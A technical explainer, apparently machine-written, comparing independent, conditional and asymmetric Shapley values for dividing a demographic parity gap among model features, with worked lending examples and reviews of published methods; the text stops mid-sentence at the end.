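# Independent and asymmetric Shapley values for explaining a demographic parity gap

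## Background: the gap, Shapley values and causal order

A lender may find that its credit model rates women as riskier borrowers than men, on average. A hospital may find that its model ranks white patients ahead of Black patients for extra care. In both cases, the institution has to work out which of the model's inputs produce the difference, because the answer will affect what it does next. Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition*, give the example of COVID-19, which hit African Americans and Hispanics harder than non-Hispanic white people. Doctors and health officials would need to respond very differently to genetic factors than to poor access to care.

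One approach is to divide the difference among the inputs, or features, using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. The rule has several versions, which can divide the same difference differently. Independent Shapley values, the standard version, treat the features as unrelated, while asymmetric Shapley values account for which features cause which.

### The demographic parity gap

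Write f for the model, X for a person's features and A for the sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, with the value 1 for one group and 0 for the other. The demographic parity gap is

E[f(X) | A = 1] − E[f(X) | A = 0],

the average prediction in one group minus the average in the other. Its sign shows which group gets the higher predictions. Whether that is an advantage depends on what the model predicts: a high score for repayment helps an applicant, and a high score for default does not.

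A model that never receives the sensitive attribute can still show a gap if other features, called proxies, carry the same information. *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) explicitly allows for such models. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) mentions zip codes as a proxy for race and résumé keywords as a proxy for gender.

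A demographic parity gap does not by itself prove that the model is at fault. If two groups default at different rates, even a model that made no errors would show a gap, as the SHAP software library's tutorial *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* points out.

The size of the gap also depends on what f returns. Many models return a probability p, but the SHAP tutorial uses log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Raising p from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 2.50. A gap in log-odds therefore gives more weight to differences among people whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1. A lender has to approve or reject each applicant, so it compares the score with a cut-off, and the gap is then the difference between the groups' approval rates.

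Two groups can have the same average score but very different approval rates. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with eleven hypothetical people. In the first group, four people score 0.4 and the fifth scores 0.9. All six people in the second group score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, so the gap in average scores is zero. But a lender with a cut-off of 0.45 would approve everyone in the second group and one person in five in the first, while a lender with a cut-off of 0.6 would approve nobody in the second group and one in five in the first. The gap in average scores equals the gap in approval rates averaged over every cut-off from 0 to 1. In this example, the second group's approval rate is 0.8 higher for cut-offs between 0.4 and 0.5, and the first group's is 0.2 higher for cut-offs between 0.5 and 0.9. The second range is four times as wide, so the two gaps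 cancel exactly in the average.

Decisions also make statistical inference harder, because a small error in a score near the cut-off can flip the decision. The confidence intervals for decision gaps in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) are valid only if such flips are rare.

Equal averages are a weaker condition than full demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in both groups. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) calls these conditions "weak" and "strong" respectively. Shapley methods divide the difference in averages. The same arithmetic works for decisions if f returns 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

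### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its players. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the resulting change in the team's earnings. That credit depends on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the players could join.

To explain a prediction, analysts treat the features as the players. They need a value function, v(S), which says what the model's output is taken to be when only the features in the set S are known. With n features, the credit of feature i is

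φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [ v(i and the features before it) − v(the features before it) ],

where the sum runs over all n! orderings.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates the rule with a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1, where an unknown feature counts as 0. The product is 0 until both features are known, when it becomes 1, so the feature that enters second gets all the credit. Each feature enters second in half of the orderings and therefore receives one half.

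Many papers write the formula as an equivalent sum over sets. The weight on a set S is |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!, the fraction of orderings in which the members of S, and no other features, come before feature i. The set version still takes 2ⁿ evaluations of v, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software usually has to approximate the values or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

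The appeal of the Shapley value lies in four axioms that no other rule satisfies together:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Nullity: a feature that never changes v, whatever else is known, gets zero.
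- Symmetry: two features get equal credit if adding either one to any set of the others has the same effect on v.

Nullity and symmetry apply to the value function v, and only indirectly to the model. Two analysts can therefore accept all four axioms, study the same model and still assign a feature different credit because they chose different value functions.

### When some features are unknown

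The marginal value function keeps the known values of the person in question and draws the unknown ones from the whole population, without regard to the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X′) ],

where x_S stands for the known values and X′ for the random draw that fills in the rest. The conditional value function draws the unknown features only from people who share the known values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

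The first of these can produce people who could not exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data with one column for marital status and another for a person's relationship within the household. If the known value is "never married", a draw from the whole population may fill in "husband". The model returns a number for this person, but nothing in its training data resembles the case. Conditional draws avoid such combinations, but they require estimating how every set of features depends on every other, which is hard with many features.

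The marginal value function is also called "interventional" or "off-manifold", and the conditional one "observational" or "on-manifold". Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation but then assumed independent features to make the computation easier. This assumption yields the interventional function, which *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes as the most common one.

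If the features are independent, both functions give the same credits. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses a linear model to show what happens when they are not. The marginal credit of a feature in this model is its coefficient times the person's value minus the average, β(x − μ). For the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, with features that average 0 and a person who has the value 1 on each, the marginal credits are 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third features are normally distributed with variance 1 and have a correlation of ρ, the marginal credits do not change, but the conditional credits become 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. The credits of the correlated pair therefore approach 2.5 each as ρ approaches 1. Similarly, a feature that the model does not use can receive conditional credit if it carries information about one that the model does use, although its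 marginal credit is always zero.

### From predictions to the gap

Shapley values explain one person's prediction at a time. For the person with features x, efficiency gives

φ(1) + … + φ(n) = f(x) − E[f(X)],

the prediction minus the average prediction for everyone. To explain a gap, average each feature's credit within each group and subtract:

Φ(i) = E[φ(i) | A = 1] − E[φ(i) | A = 0].

The population average E[f(X)] is the same for both groups, so it cancels in the subtraction. This leaves the difference between the two groups' average predictions on the right-hand side, so the credits Φ(1) to Φ(n) add up to the demographic parity gap. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) traces this decomposition to a 2020 workshop paper by Scott Lundberg. Begley and colleagues build the group difference into the value function and get the same quantity, with the groups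 subtracted in the opposite order.

For a linear model with marginal Shapley values, a feature's credit is its coefficient times the difference between its averages in the two groups.

The SHAP tutorial runs the calculation on 10,000 simulated loan applicants. The model predicts default from job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments, and none of these differs between men and women at first. The simulation then lowers women's reported income by a random amount of up to 30,000. Women's predicted risk rises above men's, and the decomposition attributes the difference to reported income.

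Credits can be positive or negative, so large credits can cancel to leave a small gap, and one feature's credit can be larger than the whole gap. A later run of the simulation under-reports women's job histories, which raises their predicted risk, and also under-reports their defaults, which lowers it. The model picks up the second error through a shopping score that happens to differ between the sexes. There is no measurable gap overall, but job history and the shopping score receive substantial credits of opposite sign. If the groups are ordered so that the gap is positive, a positive credit widens it and a negative one offsets part of it, which is also how Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) interpret signed contributions in *Shapley meets Rawls*.

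### Causal order

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, study the prognosis of 845 patients with colorectal cancer, and their graph contains the chain

genes → disease state → outcome.

Genes are a parent of disease state and an ancestor of the outcome. The outcome is a descendant of both. A path is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. A causal path is a path whose arrows all point forwards, as they do in this chain.

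In a fairness problem, the path connects the sensitive attribute A and the prediction, as in race → income → predicted risk. Pan and colleagues draw an arrow from every input to the prediction because the model computes the prediction from its inputs. A path can contribute to the gap without being causal. If a feature X influences both A and the prediction, the path A ← X → prediction also links them. When two arrows meet head to head, as in A → X ← Z, the path carries no association between A and Z unless the analyst holds X, or something X causes, fixed. Pan and colleagues call paths that carry an association active. If no active path connects the sensitive attribute and the prediction, the gap is zero.

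The ordinary Shapley value ignores all this, because it gives every ordering of the features the same weight. Frye and colleagues replace the equal weights 1/n! with weights w(π), one for each ordering π, that add up to 1:

φ(i) = Σ w(π) × [ v(i and the features before it) − v(the features before it) ].

Asymmetric Shapley values satisfy efficiency, linearity and nullity for any choice of weights. Efficiency means that the credits still add up to the gap. The values are called asymmetric because they need not satisfy symmetry.

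The usual choice is a distal ordering, in which causes enter before their effects and all other orderings get zero weight. Suppose the features are genes (G), disease state (D) and a third feature such as age (C), and the analyst knows only that G comes before D. Three of the six possible orderings remain, GDC, GCD and CGD, and each gets a weight of one third. Because genes always enter before disease state, they get credit for whatever information they carry about it, and disease state gets credit only for what it adds. A proximate ordering instead lets effects enter before their causes. Neither requires a complete causal graph. If the analyst doesn't know the order of two features, both orders are kept.

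Asymmetric weights are paired with the conditional value function. Van de Wiel and colleagues argue that anyone who accounts for the direction of an effect should also account for the correlation. The reason is clear in a linear model. With the marginal value function, a feature contributes β(x − μ) wherever it enters an ordering, so reweighting the orderings cannot change its credit.

Independent and asymmetric Shapley values differ in both the value function and the weighting of orderings. Conditional Shapley values with equal weights use the same value function as asymmetric Shapley values and the same weighting as independent ones.

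| Method | Where unknown values come from | Weight on orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Shapley values | The whole population | Equal |
| Conditional Shapley values | People who share the known values | Equal |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | People who share the known values | Unequal, usually only orderings that agree with the causal graph |

The first two rows differ only in the value function, and the last two differ only in the ordering. An analyst who compares only the first row with the last cannot tell which change moved the credit.

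## One gap divided by each method: a worked example

The hypothetical example below uses two yes-or-no features, which are enough to separate the effect of the value function from the effect of the ordering. Its figures were calculated directly, not taken from a published study.

A lender scores applicants from two groups of equal size, A = 1 and A = 0. X₁ is 1 if the applicant has a permanent job, and X₂ is 1 if the applicant has savings. In group 1, 70% of applicants have a permanent job, against 30% in group 0. Savings depend only on the job. In both groups, 75% of people with a permanent job have savings, and 25% of people without one do. The causal graph is

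A → X₁ → X₂.

The model predicts the probability of repayment from the two features and never receives the group:

f = 0.1 + 0.4·X₁ + 0.4·X₂.

An applicant scores 0.9 with both a job and savings, 0.5 with only one of them, and 0.1 with neither.

The share of applicants with savings is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6 in group 1 and 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.4 in group 0. The average predictions are therefore

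- group 1: 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.62
- group 0: 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.38

and the demographic parity gap is 0.24. In the two groups together, half of the applicants have a job, half have savings, and the average prediction is 0.5.

### Dividing the 0.24

Independent Shapley values use the marginal value function. If the lender knows only that an applicant has a job, this function fills in savings from the whole population, half of whom have savings. The prediction becomes 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, which is 0.2 above the average. For an applicant without a job, it becomes 0.3, which is 0.2 below. Savings work the same way, adding 0.2 for people who have them and subtracting 0.2 for people who don't.

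The conditional value function fills in savings from people with the same job status. Someone with a job has savings with probability 0.75, so the prediction rises to 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.8. The job now gets a credit of 0.3, because an applicant with a job probably also has savings. If the applicant does have savings, the prediction then rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and savings get 0.1. If not, it falls to 0.5 and savings get −0.3.

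There are only four kinds of applicant, so all the credits fit in one table. Each cell lists the credit for the job first, then the credit for savings.

| Applicant | Prediction | Marginal, either order | Conditional, job first | Conditional, savings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job and savings | 0.9 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| Job only | 0.5 | 0.2, −0.2 | 0.3, −0.3 | 0.3, −0.3 |
| Savings only | 0.5 | −0.2, 0.2 | −0.3, 0.3 | −0.3, 0.3 |
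| Neither | 0.1 | −0.2, −0.2 | −0.3, −0.1 | −0.1, −0.3 |

The last step is to average each feature's credit within each group and subtract one group's average from the other's. With the marginal value function, the job gets 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.16 and savings get 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.08. The model gives the two features the same coefficient, so the job gets twice as much credit only because the groups differ twice as much in jobs as in savings.

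With the conditional value function and the distal ordering, which puts the job first, the job's average credit is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.12 in group 1 and −0.12 in group 0. The difference is 0.24, the whole gap, so savings get no share of it. Among people with a job, three in four have savings, for a credit of 0.1, and one in four has none, for a credit of −0.3. Among people without a job, one in four has savings, for a credit of 0.3, and three in four have none, for a credit of −0.1. The credits average to zero in both cases, and the proportions are the same in both groups, so the average credit for savings is zero in each group.

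As long as savings depend only on the job, this method assigns none of the gap to savings, whatever the model's coefficients are. Even if the model relied almost entirely on savings, the method would assign the whole gap to the job. Individual applicants can still gain or lose up to 0.3 because of their savings, so the zero does not mean that savings are unimportant to them.

The proximate ordering enters savings first. Of the people with savings, 75% have a job, compared with 25% of those without, so the attribution to savings is now +0.3 for people who have them and −0.3 for people who don't. Savings therefore account for 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.12 of the gap, and the job accounts for the other 0.12. The job still gets some credit when it enters last because the groups differ in jobs even among people with the same savings. Among applicants with savings, 87.5% of group 1 and about 56% of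 group 0 have a job.

Conditional Shapley values with equal weights average the two orders, so the job gets (0.24 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.18 and savings get (0 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.06.

| Method | Job (X₁) | Savings (X₂) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Conditional, equal weights | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Asymmetric, distal | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Asymmetric, proximate | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

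For the same model and the same applicants, an analyst could attribute a third, a quarter, none or half of the gap to savings, depending on which of the four divisions they use. If savings came before jobs in the causal graph, the distal credits would be 0.12 each.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, derive general formulas for a linear model with two features, and these reproduce the table. When X₁ enters first, its conditional credit is

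β₁(x₁ − μ₁) + β₂α(x₁ − μ₁),

where β₁ and β₂ are the model's coefficients, μ₁ is the average of X₁, and α is the amount by which the expected value of X₂ rises when X₁ rises by one. Here α = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The first term is the direct effect of the job on the prediction, and it contributes 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to the gap. The second is the indirect effect through savings, and it contributes 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08. Independent Shapley values give the indirect 0.08 to savings, while the distal ordering gives it to the job. Crediting causal paths instead of features would avoid having to choose an owner for it.

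### Which change moved the credit

The job's credit is 0.08 higher with distal asymmetric values than with independent ones. How much of this increase is attributed to the value function and how much to the ordering depends on which the analyst changes first. Switching first to the conditional value function raises the job's credit from 0.16 to 0.18, and restricting the orderings then raises it to 0.24, which attributes 0.02 to the value function and 0.06 to the ordering. If the analyst instead restricts the orderings first and keeps the marginal value function, the credits stay at 0.16 and 0.08, and the later switch to the conditional value function produces the entire 0.08 increase in the job's credit.

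The ordering has no effect in that case because the model is additive: it adds up a separate term for each feature,

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ).

The marginal value function keeps the actual term for each known feature and replaces the term for each unknown feature with its population average. For a set S of known features,

v(S) = c + Σ (j in S) gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ (j not in S) E[gⱼ(Xⱼ)].

When feature i becomes known, its average gives way to its actual value, and every other term stays the same:

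v(S with i) − v(S) = gᵢ(xᵢ) − E[gᵢ(Xᵢ)].

The right-hand side does not depend on S, so feature i contributes the same amount wherever it enters an ordering. Any weighted average over orderings therefore gives feature i the same share of the gap, E[gᵢ(Xᵢ) | A = 1] − E[gᵢ(Xᵢ) | A = 0].

The proof holds even when the terms are curves and the features are correlated. It does not hold for the conditional value function, because learning one feature then also changes the expected values of the unknown features correlated with it. An analyst who imposes a causal order on standard SHAP values for an additive model will get the same numbers as before. This match is not evidence about whether the causal order matters, since no order could have changed the result.

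Whether a model is additive can depend on the scale of its output. A logistic regression without interaction terms is additive in log-odds but not in probabilities. With the marginal value function, the ordering cannot affect how its log-odds gap is divided, but it may affect how its probability gap is divided.

So with the marginal value function, order can matter only if the model has interactions, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example where order matters a great deal. The model multiplies three independent features that are almost always 0, and the person whose prediction is being explained has the value 1 for all three. Ordinary Shapley values give each feature a third of the credit. A single fixed ordering gives practically all of it to the last feature to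 enter, because the expected product stays close to zero until then.

Heskes and colleagues use a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two features is 1. The features are independent, and each is 1 half of the time. Knowing one of them leaves the expected output at 1/2, so the feature that enters second receives the whole difference between the output and its expected value. When the output is 1, weighting the two orderings equally gives each feature 1/4, while a fixed order gives the first feature 0 and the second 1/2. Because the features are independent, the marginal and conditional value functions are identical, so the attributions differ only because of the ordering.

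An interaction does not guarantee that order will affect the gap, however. Suppose the lender replaces its model with

f = 0.1 + 0.8·X₁·X₂,

which rewards only applicants who have both a job and savings. The gap is again 0.24. With the marginal value function, an applicant who has both gets 0.1 for the job if the job enters first and 0.4 if it enters second. Yet the job's share of the gap is 0.16 either way. Moving the job from first to second raises its credit by 0.3 for people who have both or neither, and lowers it by 0.1 for people who have only one. Both groups contain the same mix, with 75% of people having both or neither, so the average change is the same in each group and cancels in the subtraction.

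The cancellation depends on the numbers. If only 10% of group 0 had a permanent job, instead of 30%, the gap would be 0.36. With the job entering first, the marginal credits would be 0.216 for the job and 0.144 for savings, and with savings first they would be 0.264 for the job and 0.096 for savings. The job gets more credit here by entering later, whereas in the additive example with the conditional value function it got more by entering earlier. A distal ordering therefore does not always favour early causes when the value function is marginal.

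### How published work treats the two choices

Heskes and colleagues call the choice of value function and the choice of ordering "orthogonal", but much of the debate has been only about the value function. Chen and colleagues, who weight all orderings equally, conclude that the right value function depends on the application. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the uniqueness of the Shapley value means little when analysts can get very different results by changing the value function.

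*A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, a set of slides by Bucur, presents the marginal value function and the restriction to causal orderings as two separate ways to bring causality into Shapley values. It then adds a third value function, proposed by Bucur with Heskes and colleagues, which is based on what would happen to the unknown features if someone set the known ones by intervention. In the lender's case, giving people permanent jobs would increase their savings, but giving them savings would not get them jobs. The third value function therefore equals the conditional one when only the job is known and the marginal one when only savings are known. With both orderings weighted equally, these "causal Shapley values" give the job (0.24 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.20 and savings 0.04. These credits reflect the direction of the arrow without any restriction on the orderings. If the analyst also requires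 the job to enter first, they become 0.24 and 0, the same as the distal values.

The R package *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) also separates the two choices, with one setting for whether the orderings must follow a causal order and others for how it fills in unknown features. The paper lists five combinations: the conditional and causal value functions, each with and without the restriction, and the marginal value function with equal weights. It does not list the marginal value function with restricted orderings, which would give the ordinary marginal values for an additive model but could give different ones for a model with interactions.

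Jullum and colleagues compare four of these combinations on a model that predicts daily bike rentals from the date, the season and the weather. They assume that the season is a cause of the weather. With equal weights, temperature receives substantial credit and the season receives little, especially with the marginal value function. When the season has to enter first, its credit grows and temperature's falls to nearly zero. This reversal occurs even when the value function is conditional under both orderings, so changing the ordering is enough to produce it. As in the lender's example, changing the ordering under the conditional value function moves more credit than switching from the marginal to the conditional value function.

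### A feature the model never reads

The methods disagree most sharply when the model ignores one of the features. Suppose the lender stops using the job and doubles the weight on savings:

f = 0.1 + 0.8·X₂.

The average prediction is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58 in group 1 and 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42 in group 0, so the gap is 0.16.

With the marginal value function, learning about the job never changes the prediction, so the job gets 0 and savings get 0.16. With the conditional value function, learning that someone has a job raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7, because people with jobs usually have savings. Learning that someone has no job lowers it to 0.3. If the job enters first, its share of the gap is 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.16, which leaves nothing for savings. If savings enter first, the job gets nothing because savings completely determine the prediction.

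| Method | Job (never read) | Savings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Conditional, equal weights | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Asymmetric, distal | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Asymmetric, proximate | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

A feature that the model never uses can thus receive all the credit, while the only feature it does use receives none. The job feature's independent credit is 0 because changing only the job entry on an application form would leave the prediction the same. Its distal credit is 0.16 because if the applicants in group 0 had permanent jobs as often as those in group 1, more of them would have savings, their predictions would rise and the gap would close.

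The second reading depends on the causal arrow from jobs to savings. The conditional value function uses only the correlation between them, so it would return the same number if a third factor, such as family wealth, caused both. Heskes and colleagues point out that asymmetric conditional values cannot distinguish a hidden common cause from two features that influence each other. In both cases neither feature comes first, so the method averages the two orders and gives the feature the model does not read half of the credit for the association.

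None of this violates the nullity axiom, which applies to the value function, not the model. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate this with two binary features that are always equal and a model that returns the first. For a person with the value 1, the prediction is 1 and the average is 1/2. Knowing only the second feature raises the expected prediction to 1, so equal weights give each feature 1/4. Sundararajan and Najmi propose a stricter axiom, Dummy, which gives zero to any feature the model does not use. Marginal values satisfy this axiom, but conditional values do not.

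The same effect occurs with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features, and the fitted model used only three. Conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven. Chen and colleagues predicted death within five years for 25,535 participants in a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left body mass index out of the model but included it among the features to explain. It received conditional credit, which reduced the credit given to the other features.

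Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor who sees credit for a forbidden feature may wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Chen and colleagues instead see such credit as a way to detect a model that depends on an excluded sensitive feature through its correlation with others, although they note that simpler tests of correlation can do this too. Both points hold for the lender. The job's credit of 0.16 correctly shows that jobs predict the scores, but an auditor would be wrong to take it as evidence that the model uses the job. The credit also doesn't show what would happen if the lender retrained the model on different features.

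The most extreme case is when the analyst puts the sensitive attribute, A, on the list. In the original model, with its gap of 0.24, A would enter first because it causes both of the other features. Given only the group, the conditional value function returns the group's average prediction, 0.62 or 0.38. A gets the full difference of 0.24 as its credit, and the job and savings each get 0. This would happen with any model and any set of features, because the gap is defined as the difference between the group averages. A distal ordering that starts with A therefore gives no information about how the gap arises. To learn about the other features, the analyst has to leave A off the list or let it enter later.

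Limited data can create a similar result by accident. The lender's conditional averages are easy to compute because each feature has only two values and every combination is common. Income in dollars, however, may be different for every applicant. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if no two people share a value on any feature, the first feature to enter identifies the person, which gives the exact prediction, so that feature receives all the credit. With equal weights, each feature enters first equally often, so they all receive the same amount. With one fixed ordering, the whole gap would go to whichever feature the analyst had placed first, even if it had nothing to do with the prediction. Averaging over people with similar values avoids this, but when Sundararajan and Najmi tried two degrees of similarity on the diabetes data, they got different credits.

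## The case for independent values: credit what the model reads

The argument for independent Shapley values is that a model is a program that turns inputs into an output, so an explanation of the model should describe how the output responds to each input. An input that the program never reads, like the job in the lender's savings-only model, should get no credit, no matter how strongly it correlates with the inputs that the program does read.

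The distinction can have legal consequences. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, imagine a moving company that uses a program to screen job applicants. The inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions. The company may be able to defend the gap in hiring rates as a business necessity if the program relies on lifting ability, but not if it relies on gender. Correlations cannot show which input the program relies on, but the company can test for reliance on gender by replacing each applicant's gender with a randomly drawn one and checking whether the decisions change.

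Datta and colleagues tried this on US census data, with models that predict whether someone has a high income. Removing gender from the inputs of a logistic regression barely changed the correlation between gender and the prediction, from 0.218 to 0.215. But the influence of gender, measured by random replacement, fell from 0.036 to exactly 0. Both results are correct, because the second model no longer reads gender but still reads features that carry the same information. In another test on the census data, marital status had more influence than sex on the gap between men and women. Crediting only what the model reads can therefore still expose a proxy if the proxy is one of the inputs.

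### A causal argument that needs no causal graph

Janzing and colleagues use the same kind of experiment to argue for the marginal value function. They distinguish a person's true features from the entries that reach the program. For the lender's applicants, one chain is

true job → job entry → score,

and savings have a chain of their own. The causal arrow from jobs to savings connects the true features, outside the computer. If someone overwrites the job entry, the savings entry stays as it was.

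Suppose an analyst overwrites the entries in a set S with the values x_S for everyone in the population. The average score becomes

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X′)],

where "do" means that the analyst has set the values and not merely observed them. The other entries keep the distribution they had before, including their correlations with one another. Only their link with the overwritten entries is broken. The right-hand side is the marginal value function.

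If we wrote "permanent job" on every application, the lender's original model would give an average score of 0.7, while applicants who really have permanent jobs average 0.8.

This calculation requires no causal knowledge beyond the fact that the entries determine the score, which is true of any such program. The analyst doesn't need to know whether jobs lead to savings, savings lead to jobs, or family wealth leads to both, so two auditors who disagree about the causal graph will still divide the gap the same way.

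Lundberg and Lee used marginal values as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that these values are the right quantity, and that trying to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates is a mistake.

They support this with simulations of linear models with three and ten correlated features, and with smartphone data on human activity. In the smartphone test, they repeatedly picked four of 561 features and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. Marginal credits came closer than conditional ones to β(x − μ), which was used as the correct answer but is the marginal credit by definition. The tests therefore measure how far conditional credits can depart from marginal ones, but cannot establish which explanation is better.

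A test by Chen and colleagues gives the marginal credit a practical meaning, but it has a similar limitation. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the peer-to-peer site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by their credit for the predicted risk of default. Following the ranking, they set up to ten features to the average, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when they used the marginal ranking. In a model that is linear in log-odds, setting a feature to its average removes exactly its marginal credit, so no other ranking could have done better. An applicant who wants to know which entries are raising their predicted risk therefore needs marginal credits. But the test only changes entries on a form, and if an applicant found a better job, their savings and debts might change too.

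Marginal credits do not depend on the program alone, either. Sundararajan and Najmi objected that two features with the same value can get different credit even when the model just adds them. Janzing and colleagues replied that this is reasonable, because the value further from its average explains more of why the prediction is unusual. Likewise, a feature's independent share of a gap depends partly on how much the groups differ on that feature, but not on why they differ.

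### Lundberg's simulated lender

The SHAP tutorial tests Scott Lundberg's method for dividing a gap on 10,000 simulated borrowers, for whom the source of every error is known.

The simulation assigns each person a sex at random. Four hidden factors, each between 0 and 1, determine how reliable a borrower is: income stability, income amount, spending restraint and consistency. The simulation multiplies the four factors, and the 40% of people with the lowest products default. The model's four inputs, such as job history and late payments, are only imperfect signs of these factors. Since true default does not depend on sex, a gap means something has gone wrong in the data or the model.

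The tutorial builds its model with XGBoost, a software library for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. It uses 500 trees with one split each, so each tree uses a single feature and the model is additive in log-odds. Lundberg also measures the gap in log-odds, so marginal values would divide it among the features in the same way under any causal ordering. The simulation can therefore test whether the method finds the feature that contains an error, but not whether causal order matters.

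There are seven scenarios. The gap is women's average predicted risk minus men's.

| Scenario | Change to the simulation | Gap | Where the credit goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Not significant | No feature stands out |
| B | Women's reported income is too low, by up to 30,000 | Positive | Reported income |
| C | Women's late payments are under-reported, by up to 2 | Negative | Late payments |
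| D | Women's defaults are under-reported in the training data | Not significant | No feature stands out |
| E | As D, with a "brand X purchase score" that is correlated with sex | Negative | Purchase score |
| F | As E, with women's job histories also under-reported | Not measurable | Job history and purchase score, with opposite signs |
| G | As F, with sex as an input | Larger than in F | Job history and sex |

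In scenarios B and C, the method picks out the feature with the error and gets the direction right. But the tutorial acknowledges that the result in B would look the same if women really did earn less. Reported income would get the credit either way, so the SHAP values alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases. This matters because the remedies differ. If incomes are under-reported, the lender can correct the data, which would make the model more accurate and shrink the gap. If they are truly lower, the lender has to decide how to treat a real difference in risk. The simulation's code has a setting that lowers women's true incomes, but none of the seven scenarios uses it.

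Scenario D has no gap, even though the training data understate women's defaults, because none of the model's inputs indicates who is a woman. The purchase score in E provides that information, so a gap appears and the score gets the credit. The error is in the default records, not the score, so the credit identifies the input through which the error reaches the prediction, which need not be where the error arose.

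In F, the two errors offset each other on average, but not for every woman. Women who have never shopped at brand X get a worse credit assessment than they should, because their job histories are under-reported and they have no high purchase score to compensate. A lender that looked only at the overall gap would miss this.

Scenario G is meant to separate errors in the default records from errors in the features. When sex is added as a model input, all the credit that the purchase score had in F moves to sex, while job history keeps its credit. The tutorial concludes that the purchase score's credit in F came from errors in the default records and that job history's credit comes from errors in the job histories. This inference works because true default rates in the simulation are the same for men and women. In real data, sex would get credit for any difference in recorded defaults that the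 other inputs did not explain, whether or not the difference was an error.

In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) criticise Lundberg's method for comparing only averages. Their example is a model that computes X₁ − X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are coin flips recorded as 0 or 1. In one group, each person's two flips match, and in the other they differ. Each feature's credits have the same distribution in both groups, so each feature's share of the gap is zero. Yet everyone in the first group gets a prediction of 0, and everyone in the second gets 1 or −1. Lundberg's method divides the average gap correctly, because the averages are equal, but it cannot establish that the groups get the same predictions.

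Mougan and colleagues propose a stricter standard called equal treatment, which requires the credits to have the same joint distribution in both groups. The coin-flip model fails because its two credits always cancel in one group and never in the other. Scenario F would also fail, because its two features push the groups' predictions in opposite directions.

### Building the gap into the value function

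Begley and colleagues include the comparison between groups in the value function from the start. For a person with features x in group a, where a is 0 or 1, they replace the prediction f(x) with

g(x, a) = f(x) × (−1)^a / p(a),

where p(a) is the share of the population in group a. Predictions for group 0 count as positive and those for group 1 as negative. Dividing by p(a) gives the two groups equal total weight. If group 1 is a tenth of the population, each member's prediction is multiplied by −10.

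The value function fills in unknown features from the whole population, as standard SHAP does, but always keeps the person's actual group:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X′)] × (−1)^a / p(a).

By efficiency, one person's credits add up to the value with all features known minus the value with none known. When all features are known, the average over the population is

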